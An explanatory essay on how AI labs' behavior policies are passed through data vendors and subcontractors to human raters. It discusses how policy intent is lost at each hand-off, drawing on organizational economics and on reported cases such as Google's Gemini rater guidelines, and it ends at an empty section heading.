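# Subcontracting chains between AI labs and data vendors, and what happens to policy intent along the way

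## From a lab's behavior policy to a worker's label

Companies that build AI chatbots write behavior policies, which are documents describing how those chatbots should behave. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, Anthropic publishes a constitution, and labs also keep internal content standards that outsiders do not see. A policy has no effect on a model until someone turns it into training, and much of that training uses data that people make by writing answers for the model to imitate and judging answers the model has written. Many of these data workers have no contract with the lab and instead work for, or through, outside companies (vendors) that sell it the data. They usually see labeling instructions for one particular task, in the form of a document, slide deck or course, rather than the policy itself.

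Several teams and firms stand between the lab's behavior policy and the instructions a worker reads, and any of them may shorten, reword, translate or replace what it received. Policy intent may be lost along the way. Policy intent is what the lab wanted the policy to achieve, including in cases that the wording does not settle.

Google DeepMind applied a rule against medical advice to Sparrow, a chatbot it trained with human feedback. *AI Is a Lot of Work* (Dzieza, 2023) described a woman in Texas who rated Sparrow's answers for about $14 an hour. She had to weigh accuracy, helpfulness and harmlessness, and also check that the bot gave no medical or financial advice and did not talk about itself as if it were human. The rule against medical advice becomes ambiguous if a parent asks how much ibuprofen a feverish four-year-old can have. The bot might work out a dose, repeat the table printed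 on the packet, or explain when a fever needs a doctor. Whether the packet's table counts as advice depends on why DeepMind wrote the rule. It may have wanted to prevent miscalculated doses, or it may have wanted the bot to avoid discussing treatment altogether.

### How human data enters training

Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* describes training in three stages. A model first learns from a huge amount of raw, unlabeled text, typically from the web. Human work comes in at the second and third stages.

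In the second stage, data workers write examples of the behavior the lab wants, and the model learns to imitate them. Dzieza listed questions with correct answers, descriptions of programs with working code, and requests for help with crimes with polite refusals. For the medical rule, a worker would write the parent's question and then the reply the model should give.

The third stage uses comparisons. A rater, meaning a data worker who judges model outputs, sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The record of that choice is a preference label. Engineers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict the choices. In the usual formulation it assigns each answer a score *r*, and the predicted chance that raters prefer answer A to answer B is

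P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a worker prefers either one is 50 percent. If the scores differ by about 3, the predicted chance that the worker prefers the higher-scoring answer is 95 percent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the labels, and the lab then trains the chatbot to give answers that score well.

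This calculation does not include the text of the policy. If every rater knows the medical rule and picks the compliant answer 95 percent of the time, the gap in favor of compliance for that pair of answers settles near 2.9. Now suppose half the raters never received the rule and pick the compliant answer only 20 percent of the time, because a reply with a dose in it looks more helpful. The overall share drops to 57.5 percent and the gap to 0.3. The reward for compliance has shrunk by about nine-tenths, although half the raters apply the rule as well as before. A real reward model pools many prompts, so the reward would not shrink by exactly this much, but it would still shrink.

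Rubrics bring written criteria back into the scoring. A rubric is a checklist that a person or a model uses to grade a response. For the ibuprofen question, it might have one item for sending the parent to the packet or a pharmacist and another for not calculating a dose. The score is the number of items the response meets. It therefore depends on the wording chosen by the rubric's writer, who may never have seen the policy. Labs can also have a model grade responses directly against their written principles (AI feedback), which removes most of the people between the policy and the label.

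### The links of the chain

Outsiders can rarely trace a single rule from a lab's policy to a worker's label. Dzieza called the supply chain "deliberately hard to map" because the labs and companies that buy the data demand strict confidentiality, to keep the work from revealing too much about the systems they are building. Accounts of separate projects still give a fair idea of the usual links in the chain.

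Suppose the medical rule starts with a policy team, which decides that the model may explain health topics but should not tell a particular person what to take. The team's members know the reason for the rule and remember which cases they argued over. The research scientist Geoffrey Irving told Dzieza that researchers at DeepMind met every week to rate data themselves and discuss ambiguous cases, and that they consulted ethical or subject-matter experts on the tricky ones. The people in such a meeting have the authority to answer the questions that come up.

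Next, the lab's data team, the engineers and managers who order the data, turns the policy into a specification of which prompts to use, how many labels to collect, which criteria to apply and when the work is due. In our example, it might contain the line "prefer the answer that avoids medical advice", with two sample labels and no reason. The data team can still ask the policy team questions directly. It also sends corrections after seeing the first results. Dzieza worked through a task labeling clothes in photographs, whose instructions had grown through such updates to 43 printed pages. A former employee of the vendor Scale AI told him that the rules start out fairly simple, but then a thousand images come back and the client's engineers begin to argue with each other.

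At the vendor, project managers turn the specification into labeling instructions, a training course and often a qualification test. They also estimate how long each task should take, which sets the price. They can ask the client's data team questions, but they may not learn much. In New York magazine's 2026 feature on laid-off professionals who train AI, reposted as *你可能會是下個目標*, a senior employee of a large data company complained that the labs "want to keep us in the dark". Sometimes the labs are looking for a better deal, and sometimes they do not yet know what data they need. According to the feature, a lab commonly takes one batch, pauses the project to see how the data affects its model, and returns with a slightly different request. The new instructions make each task longer, so the vendor's cost estimate no longer holds, and the vendor cuts pay or hurries the workers. A manager in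 that position has a motive to reduce the medical rule to a slide that reads "no medical content".

The vendor may then pass some of the work to a sub-vendor, such as a staffing firm, a regional office or a smaller company that supplies workers. *Where does AI come from?* (Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues, 2025) traces one such arrangement, starting from a worker in France who checked whether a voice assistant had understood its users. The client, an American technology company, used a Chinese platform, which advertised the job on a Japanese website and left recruitment to a Spanish subcontractor. A contractor in Italy managed the daily work. Not every link in this chain passes on instructions, since a website can post a job without handling the guidelines. Still, a question from the French worker would have gone first to the contractor in Italy, two companies away from anyone at the client.

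Some hand-offs don't appear in any contract. In Madagascar, Tubaro and colleagues found well-rated workers who secured tasks on international platforms and passed them on to relatives and friends. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes owners of American and European accounts who hire someone in another country to do the tasks and split the pay with them. One Kenyan worker whom Dzieza interviewed had ChatGPT rate another chatbot's answers on seven criteria. In cases like these, the person or model producing the label may not have taken the course and the test that the account holder passed.

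The worker at the end of the chain gets the instructions, the course and a stream of announcements in a chat channel, but knows the buyer only as "the client" or by a code name, and so cannot ask the lab questions. Whether the worker can ask the vendor depends on the project. When Mercor, a vendor of expert work, began to recruit heavily, its workers had human supervisors they could question. Later, a television producer who asked for guidance got a picture of a corgi with the words "Use your judgment", according to the New York magazine feature. On another Mercor project, thousands of people joined and found no team leads, no help channel and no way to message one another.

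Reviewers check finished work, and the vendor often draws them from the workforce itself. The Texan rater saw colleagues become reviewers and chat administrators but didn't know why. A reviewer's grades and corrections reflect how that reviewer interprets the rule. If a reviewer fails every answer that mentions a drug, a worker who wants to keep the job will soon mark down the reply that sends the parent to a pharmacist, whatever the slide was meant to convey.

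### Who the vendors are

Spending figures are rough, but each major lab spends about $1 billion a year on human-made training data, according to a 2025 TIME investigation cited in *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025), a post on a recruitment company's blog. The post also quotes a market-research estimate that outside providers do 69 percent of all data labeling.

Tubaro and colleagues, who surveyed and interviewed data workers in France, Madagascar, Venezuela and neighboring markets, place the suppliers on a range from open marketplace to conventional firm. Amazon's Mechanical Turk was the standard example of an open marketplace. Clients posted small tasks there directly, so instructions passed through few intermediaries, but workers and clients had almost no contact beyond the task. The site once had more than 500,000 registered workers. Kauffman (2026) reported in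 *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that Amazon had set the site's closure for September 30, 2026.

Outsourcing companies at the opposite end have offices and employees. Examples include CloudFactory, based in Kenya and Nepal, and Sama, whose workers labeled toxic text for ChatGPT. In the offices that Tubaro and colleagues visited in Madagascar, workers had employment contracts, training, and daily contact with colleagues, managers and sometimes clients. On a project that lasts years, these workers have at least some way to pass questions up the chain.

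Scale AI built its business between the labs and the workers. Anyone could join its platform Remotasks, but workers had to take courses, pass exams and accept monitoring. Scale AI's *Scale and Remotasks* (2023) describes the site as supporting the company's annotation work. In March 2024 Scale cut off Remotasks workers in Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan, according to the journalist Jon Gold, who cites the magazine Rest of World. AI Gig Jobs' *scale ai*, an anonymous job guide, lists Remotasks as largely merged into Outlier, Scale's other platform, but there is no firmer confirmation. Outlier was running in autumn 2026, when a privacy group filed five complaints about how it monitors workers. Popular AI's *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (2026) covers the complaints and Scale's denial.

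Scale advertises more than 700,000 contributors with degrees. Its latest valuation, $29 billion, comes from a deal in which Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49 percent non-voting stake (Sina Finance, *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官*, 2026). But the company is turning toward business and government customers. In early December 2026 it cut dozens of jobs in the team that serves AI labs, though it said it still invests in that business (Faisal, *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*, 2026).

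Surge AI is more selective and recruits workers through sites under other names, mainly DataAnnotation. Its chief executive, Edwin Chen, put the pool at 100,000 people in 2023. The only recent figures are 50,000 contractors and annualized revenue of $1.4 billion. They come from the job-advice site aitrainer.work and are weak evidence. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists Surge, DataAnnotation, Outlier and Mercor among the brokers active in October 2026.

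Under a staffing contract, a vendor supplies people to one client for an extended period. GlobalLogic, an engineering-services company owned by Hitachi, has supplied Google with raters for its Gemini models this way. The raters may work on the client's products every day and still have a different company as their employer and first point of contact.

Expert marketplaces have grown fastest. Mercor started in 2023 as a recruitment site whose software interviewed job candidates, and turned to training data when AI developers kept asking it for professionals. Its co-founder Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, wrote that it has raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion and has more than five million experts in its network. Investors had valued it at half as much a year earlier. Its revenue passed an annual rate of $2 billion in June 2026, according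 to Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*. Companies that build foundation models supplied about 91 percent of its income in the first half of the year, and about two-thirds of its revenue goes to contractors, according to a summary of reporting by the news site The Information in 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Far fewer people need instructions at one time than the network's size suggests. Mercor's own figure, in the New York magazine feature, was around 30,000 a week.

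### From labels to rubrics

Mercor's rise follows a change in what the labs buy. In 2023, Dzieza reported, a basic preference label sold for about $1, while an expert's rating could cost $50 or more. By early 2025, people in the industry worried that training on such ratings produced chatbots that sounded clever but were still unreliable. Programming was the exception, because a computer can check whether code runs. Labs therefore set out to create comparable tests for law, finance, advertising and many other fields, and together paid professionals billions of dollars to write the criteria for them.

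The New York magazine feature reports that on a typical project of this kind, a worker writes a prompt, the ideal reply (a "golden output") and a detailed checklist, or rubric, that defines it. Other workers grade the rubric or use it to grade a model's replies. Some clients accept only prompts on which their current model fails. Mercor also has teams of lawyers, bankers or consultants invent a company and produce a hundred or more documents for it, which a second team uses to make the model fail and to write more rubrics. Workers therefore receive material from one another as well as from further up the chain.

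A preference rater applies a criterion that somebody else wrote, while a rubric writer produces the criterion, which may be used to score a great many answers. A pediatric nurse writing the rubric for the ibuprofen question would reasonably award points for the correct dose by weight. If nobody told the nurse about the medical rule, the model would earn points for breaking it. Most rubrics concern professional competence and don't involve behavior policy. The danger arises when a rubric involves both, which happens often in medicine, law and finance.

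### Four kinds of loss

A rule can suffer at a hand-off, the point where instructions pass from one team or firm to the next, in four ways.

*Omission* means dropping a rule. The data team's specification covers accuracy and helpfulness but leaves out the rule on medical advice. This is a loss only if the rule applies to cases in the task, so an order for programming data doesn't need it.

*Distortion* means that a rule's meaning changes along the way. For example, "Do not tell a person what to take" becomes "no medical content", which also forbids explaining what a fever is. Dropping an exception is also distortion, because the remaining rule covers different cases.

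*Addition* means that someone downstream invents a rule. For example, a reviewer may insist that every answer about health end with advice to see a doctor. That could be a sensible habit, but the lab never chose it. A supervisor who replies "Use your judgment" invites each worker to add their own rules.

*Staleness* means that an old version of a rule stays in use. For example, the lab decides to allow doses quoted from a packet, but the vendor's course still teaches the ban. This can easily happen when projects stop for weeks and then resume with new requirements. Staleness differs from distortion because the outdated rule was once correct.

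Vagueness in the policy is a different problem, because no intermediary caused it. Four DeepMind researchers who took a turn at rating Sparrow debated whether it had assumed the gender of a user who wanted relationship advice. In an early OpenAI project on summaries, researchers agreed only 60 percent of the time that a summary was good. Giving every worker the unaltered policy would not have settled either disagreement. A long chain can make vagueness worse, since it separates workers from the people who could clear it up.

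Workers also make mistakes when the rules reach them unchanged. A tired rater can miss a dose in the ninth paragraph of an answer. Others mislabel text because they lack background. When Surge relabeled a Google dataset of Reddit posts sorted by emotion, its staff judged 30 percent of the labels wrong, including one that classed "hell yeah my brother" as annoyance. Google had sent the posts to workers in India without the surrounding context. Surge used this result to advertise its own quality, and nothing in it indicates that anyone along the way had changed the definition of annoyance.

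Any of these causes can produce a bad label, so the label alone doesn't show which one did. To find out, an investigator needs the policy and the worker's instructions from the same project and date, and people outside the lab and its vendors seldom have both.

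## What theory predicts about instructions passed through several firms

Economists and political scientists studied how orders change on their way down an organization long before there was a market for training data. Most of their models describe layers of management inside one organization rather than a chain of separate companies. In both cases, though, the people who do the work learn what the people at the top want from someone in between.

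### Loss that compounds

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, wanted to explain why companies do not grow forever. He defined control as the fraction *a* of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. If a company has *n* levels and *a* is the same between each pair, the fraction that survives to the bottom is

A = a^(n−1).

*The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) gives a two-step example. If 90 percent of instructions survive the first step and 95 percent of those survive the second, 85.5 percent of the original instructions arrive.

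Williamson gave two reasons for the loss. First, messages change as people repeat them, a claim he based on the psychologist Bartlett's experiments with chains of retelling. Second, managers have limited time, so an executive who takes on more subordinates gives each of them less detailed instructions. Williamson expected some loss even when nobody disobeys and everyone has the same goals, and more when goals differ.

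The total loss over several hand-offs is easy to underestimate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lab's policy on health questions contains 20 distinctions, such as the one between quoting the dose on a packet and calculating a dose. The policy passes from the policy team to the data team, then to a vendor, a sub-vendor and finally a worker, which makes four hand-offs. If each distinction has a 0.9 probability of surviving each hand-off, its probability of surviving all four is 0.9^4 = 0.656. On average, each hand-off loses at most two distinctions, but only about 13 of the 20 reach the worker.

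The economists Marris and Mueller argued that errors add up linearly instead of compounding. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that a link can only damage what reached it intact. The dispute hardly matters for a chain this short, because four linear losses of 10 percent would leave 12 distinctions instead of the 13 left by compounding.

It matters more whether different links lose different distinctions. The calculation treats the losses as independent. But if two of the 20 distinctions are so fiddly that any project manager would cut them, and the other 18 are obvious enough for everyone to keep, then the first hand-off loses those two and the other 18 survive however long the chain is.

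Removing layers also leaves each manager with more people to instruct and less time for each, and van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn note that the net effect can be good or bad. A lab that dropped its vendors would have to explain its policy to thousands of raters itself.

### What later links can repair

Information theory sets a limit on repairs. Let X be the lab's policy, Y the vendor's instructions and Z what the worker understands. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

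I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. This is the data processing inequality. Suppose the policy is equally likely to allow or forbid quoting a dose from the packet, and the vendor's slide would read the same either way. However carefully the worker studies the slide, the best available strategy is to guess, and half the guesses will be wrong.

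The inequality still allows a good paraphrase to keep all the information. A missing rule also doesn't always lead to bad labels. Raters who never received a rule against insulting the user would probably apply it anyway, because most people would expect one. The most harmful losses are distinctions that a sensible person would not guess.

Majority voting cannot restore a rule that never reached the raters. If five independent raters know the rule and are each right 80 percent of the time, their majority is right 94 percent of the time. If they don't know the rule and each has a 50 percent chance of being right, so does their majority. If common sense favors the wrong answer, the majority is wrong more often than a single rater. In the earlier ibuprofen example, raters without the medical rule picked the compliant answer only 20 percent of the time, so a majority of five would pick it about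 6 percent of the time. The labels would look more consistent but be further from the policy.

Questions sent back up the chain do bring in new information. If they repair half the losses at each hand-off, each hand-off keeps 95 percent of the distinctions, and about 16 of the 20 survive after four hand-offs (0.95^4 = 0.815). But people have to notice a gap before they can ask about it, so they ask about vague rules but usually not about missing ones. It also matters who answers, because a vendor's project manager cannot restore a distinction that the lab's data team left out. The limit above no longer applies if a worker can ask the policy team or read the policy itself, since either one bypasses the hand-off where the distinction was lost.

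*Control loss and Fayol's gangplanks* derives Williamson's decay from a network model of social influence and shows that ties between colleagues at the same level ("gangplanks") can also limit it. The benefit grows with the number of people under each superior, but it depends on the superior still influencing them while they influence one another. In data work, a chat channel could spread a correct reading of a rule from one worker to hundreds, but it could spread a mistaken one just as fast. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* explores other remedies in simulated hierarchies of 3 to 11 levels, including mentoring and a second reporting line, which a lab researcher could roughly provide by regularly answering raters' questions.

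The lab also needs accurate reports from the firms below it to find out whether its instructions worked. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn simulated a boss and an honest, obedient worker who exchange orders and reports, with some random garbling each time. In eight of ten runs, control suddenly collapsed and stayed low. A boss with a poor picture of the work asks for the wrong information, which makes the picture worse. The collapse depends heavily on one assumption. In an earlier version, the quality of the worker's reports fell in proportion to the quality of the boss's requests, and control varied without collapsing. The collapse appeared only after the researchers made this relationship steeper by raising it to the power 1.2. They cite psychological experiments to justify the change, but acknowledge that the model "does not prove anything". The simulation is best read as a warning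 to labs that judge a vendor only by the statistics they thought to ask for.

### What a vendor has reason to neglect

The discussion so far has assumed that everyone in the chain is trying to pass the policy on. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers jobs with several parts, only some of which the client can measure. One example is teachers whose pay depends on test scores, who may therefore spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

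In a simple version, an agent divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one. The client pays a fixed sum plus a rate α for each unit of measured output. How tiring the work is depends only on total effort, not on how the agent divides it. Because the unmeasured task earns nothing extra, the agent puts all the effort into the measured one whenever α is positive. If the work is worthless without the unmeasured part, the client does best to set α at zero and pay a fixed fee. This holds even if the agent does not mind financial risk. It assumes that people will do some work without a bonus and will divide that work as the client wishes.

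In less extreme cases some bonus can still be worthwhile. The best rate is then

α = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the client. The C terms describe how the agent's marginal costs rise with effort, and C₁₂ is positive when effort on one task makes the other more costly. The denominator includes the agent's dislike of risk, *r*, and the noise in the measurement, σ². The second term in the numerator lowers the rate, so the client should pay less for measured output when the unmeasured task is more valuable or the two tasks compete more.

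A data vendor's client can count labels and ask for an accuracy score. But if accuracy means agreement with the vendor's own reviewers or answer key, it measures how well workers follow the vendor's version of the rules. If the slide reads "no medical content" and the raters obey it perfectly, the vendor can report 100 percent accuracy while its raters mark down every reply that correctly quotes a packet. A vendor whose income depends on volume and this kind of accuracy has little reason to ask the client why the rule exists, because asking takes time and the answer might show that thousands of finished labels are wrong.

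Adding reviewers will not necessarily fix this. *Incentives in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee, 2009) describes a model by the economist Jean Tirole in which a supervisor can hide evidence but cannot invent it. If hiding evidence benefits the worker, the two can make a side deal and act as one party against the client. A vendor's raters and reviewers may both suffer if the client sees a poor score, which would give them a shared reason to hide it. The client can reward supervisors for reporting bad news, but that makes supervision more expensive.

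As another remedy, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another. A lab could pay per item for routine labels and give the ambiguous cases to a small team with fixed pay. Deciding which cases are ambiguous is difficult, because a rater with the wrong rule may find a hard case easy.

### Discretion at the end of the chain

Even if a policy arrived complete, someone would still have to apply it. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1980) studied teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public, and argued that their decisions and routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out". Legislators and senior officials set the broad terms, but citizens experience the policy through these workers' decisions.

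Lipsky doubted that more detailed rules could remove this discretion. Some situations are too complicated to script, and the public wants officials to respond to individual circumstances. Long rulebooks can even increase discretion. Welfare regulations were so numerous and changed so often that staff could enforce only the basic ones consistently. The 43 pages of clothes-labeling instructions that Dzieza worked through could similarly increase the discretion of a rater with a few minutes per item.

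He also thought that managers care about results, while workers need to get through the caseload, avoid trouble and keep some autonomy. Workers develop shortcuts that may contradict official policy, even though the agency could not cope without them. A rater under time pressure might mark down any answer that gives a dose in milligrams. If enough raters share the habit, the reward model will learn it, even if it contradicts the policy.

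The comparison has limits. Lipsky's workers meet the people their decisions affect, and many have some claim to professional status. He treated discretion as a matter of degree, with little of it in jobs such as traffic duty. Closely monitored raters who choose between two answers have less discretion than a teacher, while an expert who writes a rubric has much more. *Street Level Bureaucracy and the Corrupted World of Management* objects that Lipsky gives too little attention to managers, who have significant discretion themselves and shape that of their staff. This objection applies especially to data work, where a vendor's project managers write the instructions that determine how much workers can decide.

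### The case for intermediaries

An intermediary can also improve instructions. A policy team writes for colleagues who remember the arguments behind each rule. A good project manager at a vendor may know that "medical advice" has no exact equivalent in the raters' language, that new raters reward long answers, and that raters need three contrasting examples before they apply a rule the same way. The policy team may know none of this, and may not have time to learn it for every country and task.

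Mookherjee sets out a formal version of the argument, developed with Melumad and Reichelstein. In their model, agents know more than they can tell the principal, the party at the top, because the two sides may lack a shared vocabulary or the principal may lack the time to process long reports. Each agent knows its own costs exactly but can choose only from a limited list of messages, so a principal who makes every decision works from compressed reports. A manager with authority over the subcontract can use local knowledge in full. Mookherjee calls this the "flexibility gain" and weighs it against the loss of control when the manager uses that authority for private benefit.

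Delegation always does better than central control under three conditions, however long the list of messages is, provided it is finite. The principal must contract with the manager before the manager deals with the subcontractor, and the manager must be willing to bear risk. The principal must also be able to monitor either what the manager pays the subcontractor or how much of the work the manager does personally. If the principal can monitor neither, central control may work better. A lab that buys finished labels without knowing which sub-vendors made them, or on what terms, is closer to this case. Extra layers can also add cost, since in some of these models the firm at each layer uses its private information to keep a margin.

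These models are about production costs, but the same trade-off applies to instructions. The data processing inequality limits what a perfect reader could extract from a text. Hurried raters extract less than that, so a vendor's rewrite can still help them. Suppose they receive all 20 distinctions in the lab's original wording and apply 60 percent of them, or 12, correctly. A vendor's version keeps only 16, but its examples are so clear that raters apply 90 percent correctly, or about 14. They then follow more of the policy despite receiving less of it. If the vendor's version keeps only 13 distinctions, the same 90 percent gives just under 12, and the advantage disappears.

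People's effort need not weaken as a chain gets longer. Mookherjee describes a model by Calvo and Wellisz in which supervisors at every level are as likely to be checked as the workers below them. This arrangement can repeat through any number of layers, so a firm can grow without limit, but it works only if people cannot predict the checks. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject the model's result because of its "brave additional assumptions", while Mookherjee reports that it holds in several more realistic versions. The dispute matters little for policy intent. Surprise audits can make raters work harder, but working harder does not help them follow a rule that is missing from their instructions.

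### What decides between the two predictions

In the invented example, four hand-offs without questions leave 65.6 percent of the policy. To match the results of giving raters the original, rewriting would have to make them about 1.5 times as likely to apply each surviving distinction. If questions repair half the losses, the factor falls to about 1.2. A vendor could plausibly achieve that with a confusing policy and inexperienced raters, but not with a policy that raters already apply correctly 90 percent of the time, because even perfect application would be an improvement of only about 1.1 times.

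The number of rewrites matters more than the number of companies. Bartlett's subjects retold stories from memory, but labeling instructions are written documents. A sub-vendor that forwards the vendor's file unchanged loses nothing from it, though readers may still misunderstand it. A chain of five firms in which only one rewrites the instructions could preserve more of the original instructions than a single vendor whose project manager, trainers and reviewers each write their own version.

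The result then depends on the share of distinctions each rewrite keeps, and small differences in that share have large effects. The table shows how many of the 20 distinctions would survive four hand-offs under different assumptions.

| Chance that a hand-off keeps a distinction | Survive without questions | Survive if questions repair half the losses |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 18.4 | 19.2 |
| 90% | 13.1 | 16.3 |
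| 80% | 8.2 | 13.1 |

Theory does not establish which row is right. Williamson assumed a rate of loss and worked out its consequences. Mookherjee notes that later economists tried to derive the rate from people's incentives but did not fully succeed. As of his 2009 survey, nobody had built a formal theory of the part of the loss that comes from noise and errors in communication. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model gives the direction in which a vendor's effort will shift, but the size of the shift depends on costs that the client usually cannot see.

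Counting distinctions is also a crude measure, because some matter far more than others. A vendor could drop seven of the 20 and leave almost every label unchanged if those seven concern questions users rarely ask. But on a project about children's medicines, dropping only the exception for packet doses could make a large share of the labels wrong.

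## Leaked and published labeling instructions

Google's chain comes closest to letting readers compare a lab's policy with its raters' instructions. Google publishes rules for its AI products, and journalists have seen instructions that GlobalLogic gave to the people who rate Gemini. Some of those raters came through smaller recruiting firms, many of which The Christian Science Monitor found competing for GlobalLogic's contracts.

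### Google's rules on hateful and explicit content

Google publishes both its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which covers what users may not do with its AI tools, and its *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app*, which cover what Gemini should not produce. The app guidelines are closer to raters' work because raters judge Gemini's answers rather than users' conduct.

Google's use policy bans hate speech, harassment and pornography, among other things. In December 2024 Google added a paragraph that allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, "or where harms are outweighed by substantial benefits to the public". Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2023) had already exempted scientific, educational, documentary and artistic work, but only from the ban on sexually explicit content.

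Google simplified the new paragraph in its announcement, *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, which describes exceptions for "certain educational, artistic, journalistic or academic use cases". The announcement adds journalism, which is not in the policy, and omits the policy's weighing of harm against public benefit. A vendor's trainer who worked from the announcement would not learn about that weighing. Google also wrote that the update introduced no new policies and did not change enforcement.

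In April 2025 GlobalLogic sent its raters new guidelines, which the Guardian later saw. Under these guidelines, it was not a safety violation for Gemini to repeat hateful, harassing or sexually explicit content that the user had supplied. Rachel Sawyer, one of the raters, told the newspaper that Gemini could repeat a racial slur the user had typed but could not come up with one itself. Sawyer said the change came in February and recalled that Gemini had previously not been allowed to use slurs at all. Google replied that its policy on hate speech had not changed.

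Sawyer's version is slightly more permissive than the document, because "may repeat" suggests that nothing is wrong with the answer. An answer that does not count as a safety violation can still be bad, and a rater may have to mark it down for tone or helpfulness under another heading.

The gap between the document and the public policy is wider. Google's public exception depends on the content's purpose and whom it benefits, while GlobalLogic's rule depends on who wrote the words first. Three invented requests show where the results differ.

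| Request | Google's public exception | GlobalLogic's rule |
|---|---|---|
| A user pastes a racist leaflet and asks for a translation to give to the police | Probably allowed, because the benefit is clear | No violation |
| A user types an insult about a coworker's religion and asks for it back in capitals, to print as a poster | Forbidden | No violation |
| A history teacher asks for a typical propaganda slogan from the 1930s without supplying one | Possibly allowed, as education | Violation |

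Someone between Google and the raters may have dropped the benefit condition. The dates fit, since the instructions changed within a few months of the policy. If so, the loss is serious, because raters would approve the poster. But a project manager shortening Google's exception would more likely have written "allowed for education" or "allowed if useful". Shortening alone seems unlikely to turn a test of purpose into a test of authorship.

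GlobalLogic's rule may instead come from an internal Google policy that outsiders have not seen. Google Research (2023) wrote that its early safety evaluations had been inconsistent because raters lacked standard definitions, and that it had introduced "policy-aligned rater guidelines" to fix this. Google therefore had at least one layer of guidelines between its policies and its raters. The rule also makes sense for measurement, because a team that wants to know how often Gemini introduces hate speech should not count faithful translations of a hateful leaflet. Google writes in the app guidelines that "context matters", which leaves room for such a rule, but it does not mention repetition there.

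If Google's reply to the Guardian and Sawyer's memory are both accurate, the instructions on slurs changed in early 2025 while the policy stayed the same. The total ban and the partial permission that replaced it cannot both have matched that policy, unless the rating task also changed. The old ban may have misstated the policy, and the April document may have corrected it.

The rule more likely came from an unseen internal policy, but the benefit condition could still have been lost along the way. Google's internal text might allow repetition unless the user wants the words for harassment, and GlobalLogic might have kept only the part about repetition. Google's internal text from the same month would be needed to settle the question.

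### Rating outside one's expertise

Google's role is clearer in a change to the rule about which prompts raters could skip. Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* describes the change as a directive from Google that GlobalLogic relayed. Until December 2024, GlobalLogic's raters were supposed to skip a prompt if they lacked "critical expertise" in its subject, such as coding or math. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which draws on TechCrunch's reporting, quotes the replacement: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters now had to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and note that they did not know the field. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful content that required a special consent form. Android Authority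 gives the same old and new wording.

One contractor objected that skipping was surely meant to improve accuracy by passing the prompt to "someone better". Google told Engadget that raters also give feedback on style and format, and that the new wording should not necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy because raters judge only what they understand. The contractor had inferred a sensible purpose for the old rule but apparently had not heard the reason for the new one.

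Google's explanation works if raters only score accuracy and presentation separately, but less well if they must also choose an overall winner. A rater with no medical training might prefer an answer with clear headings and the wrong dose of ibuprofen for a child over a correct but clumsy one, because they can judge the formatting but not the dose. In its app guidelines, Google says Gemini should not produce medical information that conflicts with established consensus, but a rater has to know the consensus to apply that rule.

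The note about missing expertise could repair much of the damage if someone reads it. In a hypothetical batch of 100 ratings of medical answers, 20 come from people who know the subject and are right 90 percent of the time, and 80 come from people who are right 55 percent of the time. If the lab pools everything, 62 of the 100 ratings are right. If it keeps the notes attached, it can set the 80 aside and use the other 20, of which 18 are right. If the vendor exports the scores without the notes, the lab cannot tell from the scores alone which ratings to set aside.

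Google defended the new wording, so this is not a case of intermediaries changing a rule. But the change conflicts with a plan Google Research described a year earlier, in which automated raters would handle routine cases and send complex or ambiguous ones to humans for expert rating. Different teams with different budgets may have made the two decisions.

### Whether the ratings reach the model

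Google has twice played down the influence of these raters. In 2024 it told Engadget that the ratings were a "helpful data point" for measuring its systems but "do not directly impact our algorithms". In 2025 it told the Guardian that they did not directly affect its "algorithms or models", a statement quoted in Tangermann's *It Turns Out That Google's AI Is Being Trained by an Army*. If GlobalLogic's ratings serve only as measurements, a distorted rule would give Google a false picture of Gemini without changing how Gemini behaves.

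The word "directly" matters in Google's statement because, in preference training, ratings affect a chatbot only through a reward model. The *Google Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models includes an answer that lists human preference data among the material Google used after the initial training. That data could have come from other workers, so it does not contradict Google's statement.

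In a comparable case, about 16,000 contract raters score Google's search results, according to *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026). No single score changes a web page's ranking, but Google uses the combined data to test and train its rankings. Measurements can also affect a product without being used to train it. If a team compares two versions of Gemini and releases the one with fewer recorded violations, the definition of a violation affects which version is released.

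### Scale AI's files and Meta's standards

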